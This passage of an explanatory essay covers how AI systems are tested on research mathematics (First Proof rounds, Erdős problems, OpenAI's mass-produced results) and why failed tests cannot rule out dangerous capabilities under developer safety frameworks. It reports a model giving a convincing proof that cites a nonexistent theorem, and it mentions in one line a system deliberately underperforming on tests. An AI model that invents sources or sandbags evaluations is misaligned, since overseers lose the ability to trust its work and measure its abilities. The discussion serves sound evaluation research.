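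The people who posed the First Proof problems have solved them, so the problems are not truly open. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, encrypted the answers to the first ten so that no model could have read them. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers found that public models confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI estimated, with feedback from outside experts, that an unreleased model had probably solved at least five. That figure is hard to compare with later figures because the organizers did not formally grade the first round or enforce its rules against human help.

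For the June round, the organizers ran every system themselves, without human help and with a 24-hour limit. They used animal names to hide the systems' identities, and referees sorted the solutions into four grades, from essentially flawless to reject. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, meaning corrections too routine to need rechecking. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed.

Expert referees can also grade questions without a complete answer key. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds, and the mathematicians who posed it had proved it only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One system passed by proving it for other values, some of which had apparently not been proved before.

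Referees are needed because a wrong proof can look convincing. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems often worked out the routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one. Checking these proofs took 30 specialists, while anyone with a calculator can check most of the Jacobian counterexample.

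In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the system ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra, which cost only $36 to run, had solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, solved none. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system got one attempt per problem. With only ten problems, seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, and the rise from one round to the next could partly reflect easier problems.

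The Erdős problems are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. A Google DeepMind team led by Tony Feng ran a Gemini model on 700 problems that the site marked as open. The team settled 13, but for eight of these the model had found an already published solution. Experts graded 200 candidate answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had evidently meant.

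OpenAI's release in October 2026 was much larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. About 63% of the results (about 6% of the problems) were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Complete proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program, accompanied 42% of the results. Such a proof is reliable for the statement in the computer file, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question, as the Erdős results show.

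An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%. The later run used only about three hours of ordinary computing per result, and Leech and colleagues infer that, unlike the earlier one, it did not rely on thousands of cooperating agents. A success rate on open problems depends on which problems the developer poses and how much it spends on each, so neither 9% nor 45% is a fixed property of a model.

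### Showing a skill and ruling one out

A single verified success proves that a system can do something under at least one set of conditions, just as the crew of Flight 232 showed that people could steer that aircraft with its throttles. A failure proves only that one attempt didn't work with particular instructions, tools and time. Showing that the system lacks the skill would require ruling out success with every other combination of these.

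First Proof's June round shows how misleading a failure can be. Before accepting the ten problems, their authors tried them on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any. A month later, systems with more time or stronger models solved seven. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the organizers wanted problems that models could not solve in the quick tests. The most successful systems also relied on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the authors had not been able to try.

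The setup made a large difference even with the same underlying model. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, asked once per problem, failed Problem 5, on random heat flow. ProofCouncil, which relies mainly on that model but runs it through a more elaborate procedure, produced a flawless proof that impressed the referees. A tester who tried only the single prompt would have missed this ability, as testers did with the harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. ProofCouncil cost $313 on that problem, compared with $11 for the single prompt.

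If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, a tester can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1%, by the same formula that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. But if the chance is 1%, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% limit also applies only to the setup that was tested, and a better prompt or a new tool may raise the chance above it.

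AI developers face this problem when they need to know whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. Most large developers have published a safety framework that describes which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Testing can't prove that a capability is absent, so the frameworks are meant to reduce the chance that one goes undetected.

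One approach is to try hard to elicit a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests that approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, using its most capable settings and a version that rarely refuses. Another is to leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds that should warn the company before a model can reach a dangerous level between two rounds of testing.

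Developers also retest because a model can become more useful after release as people find better ways to use it. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new comprehensive tests after a model's abilities had improved by an amount equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of better elicitation methods had accumulated.

When tests can't rule out a capability with confidence, a developer can act as if the model had it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. This approach makes developers more likely to restrict a harmless model unnecessarily,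 but less likely to release a dangerous one without protection.

None of these measures fully protects against a system that deliberately underperforms on a test. A safety margin also works best if abilities grow gradually, so that a model improves somewhat on the warning tests before it becomes dangerous. The ciphers are a worrying precedent, because Jaff's attempts with other models had produced no verified solution for months, and then amateurs using the newest models solved most of Tomokiyo's list in a few weeks.
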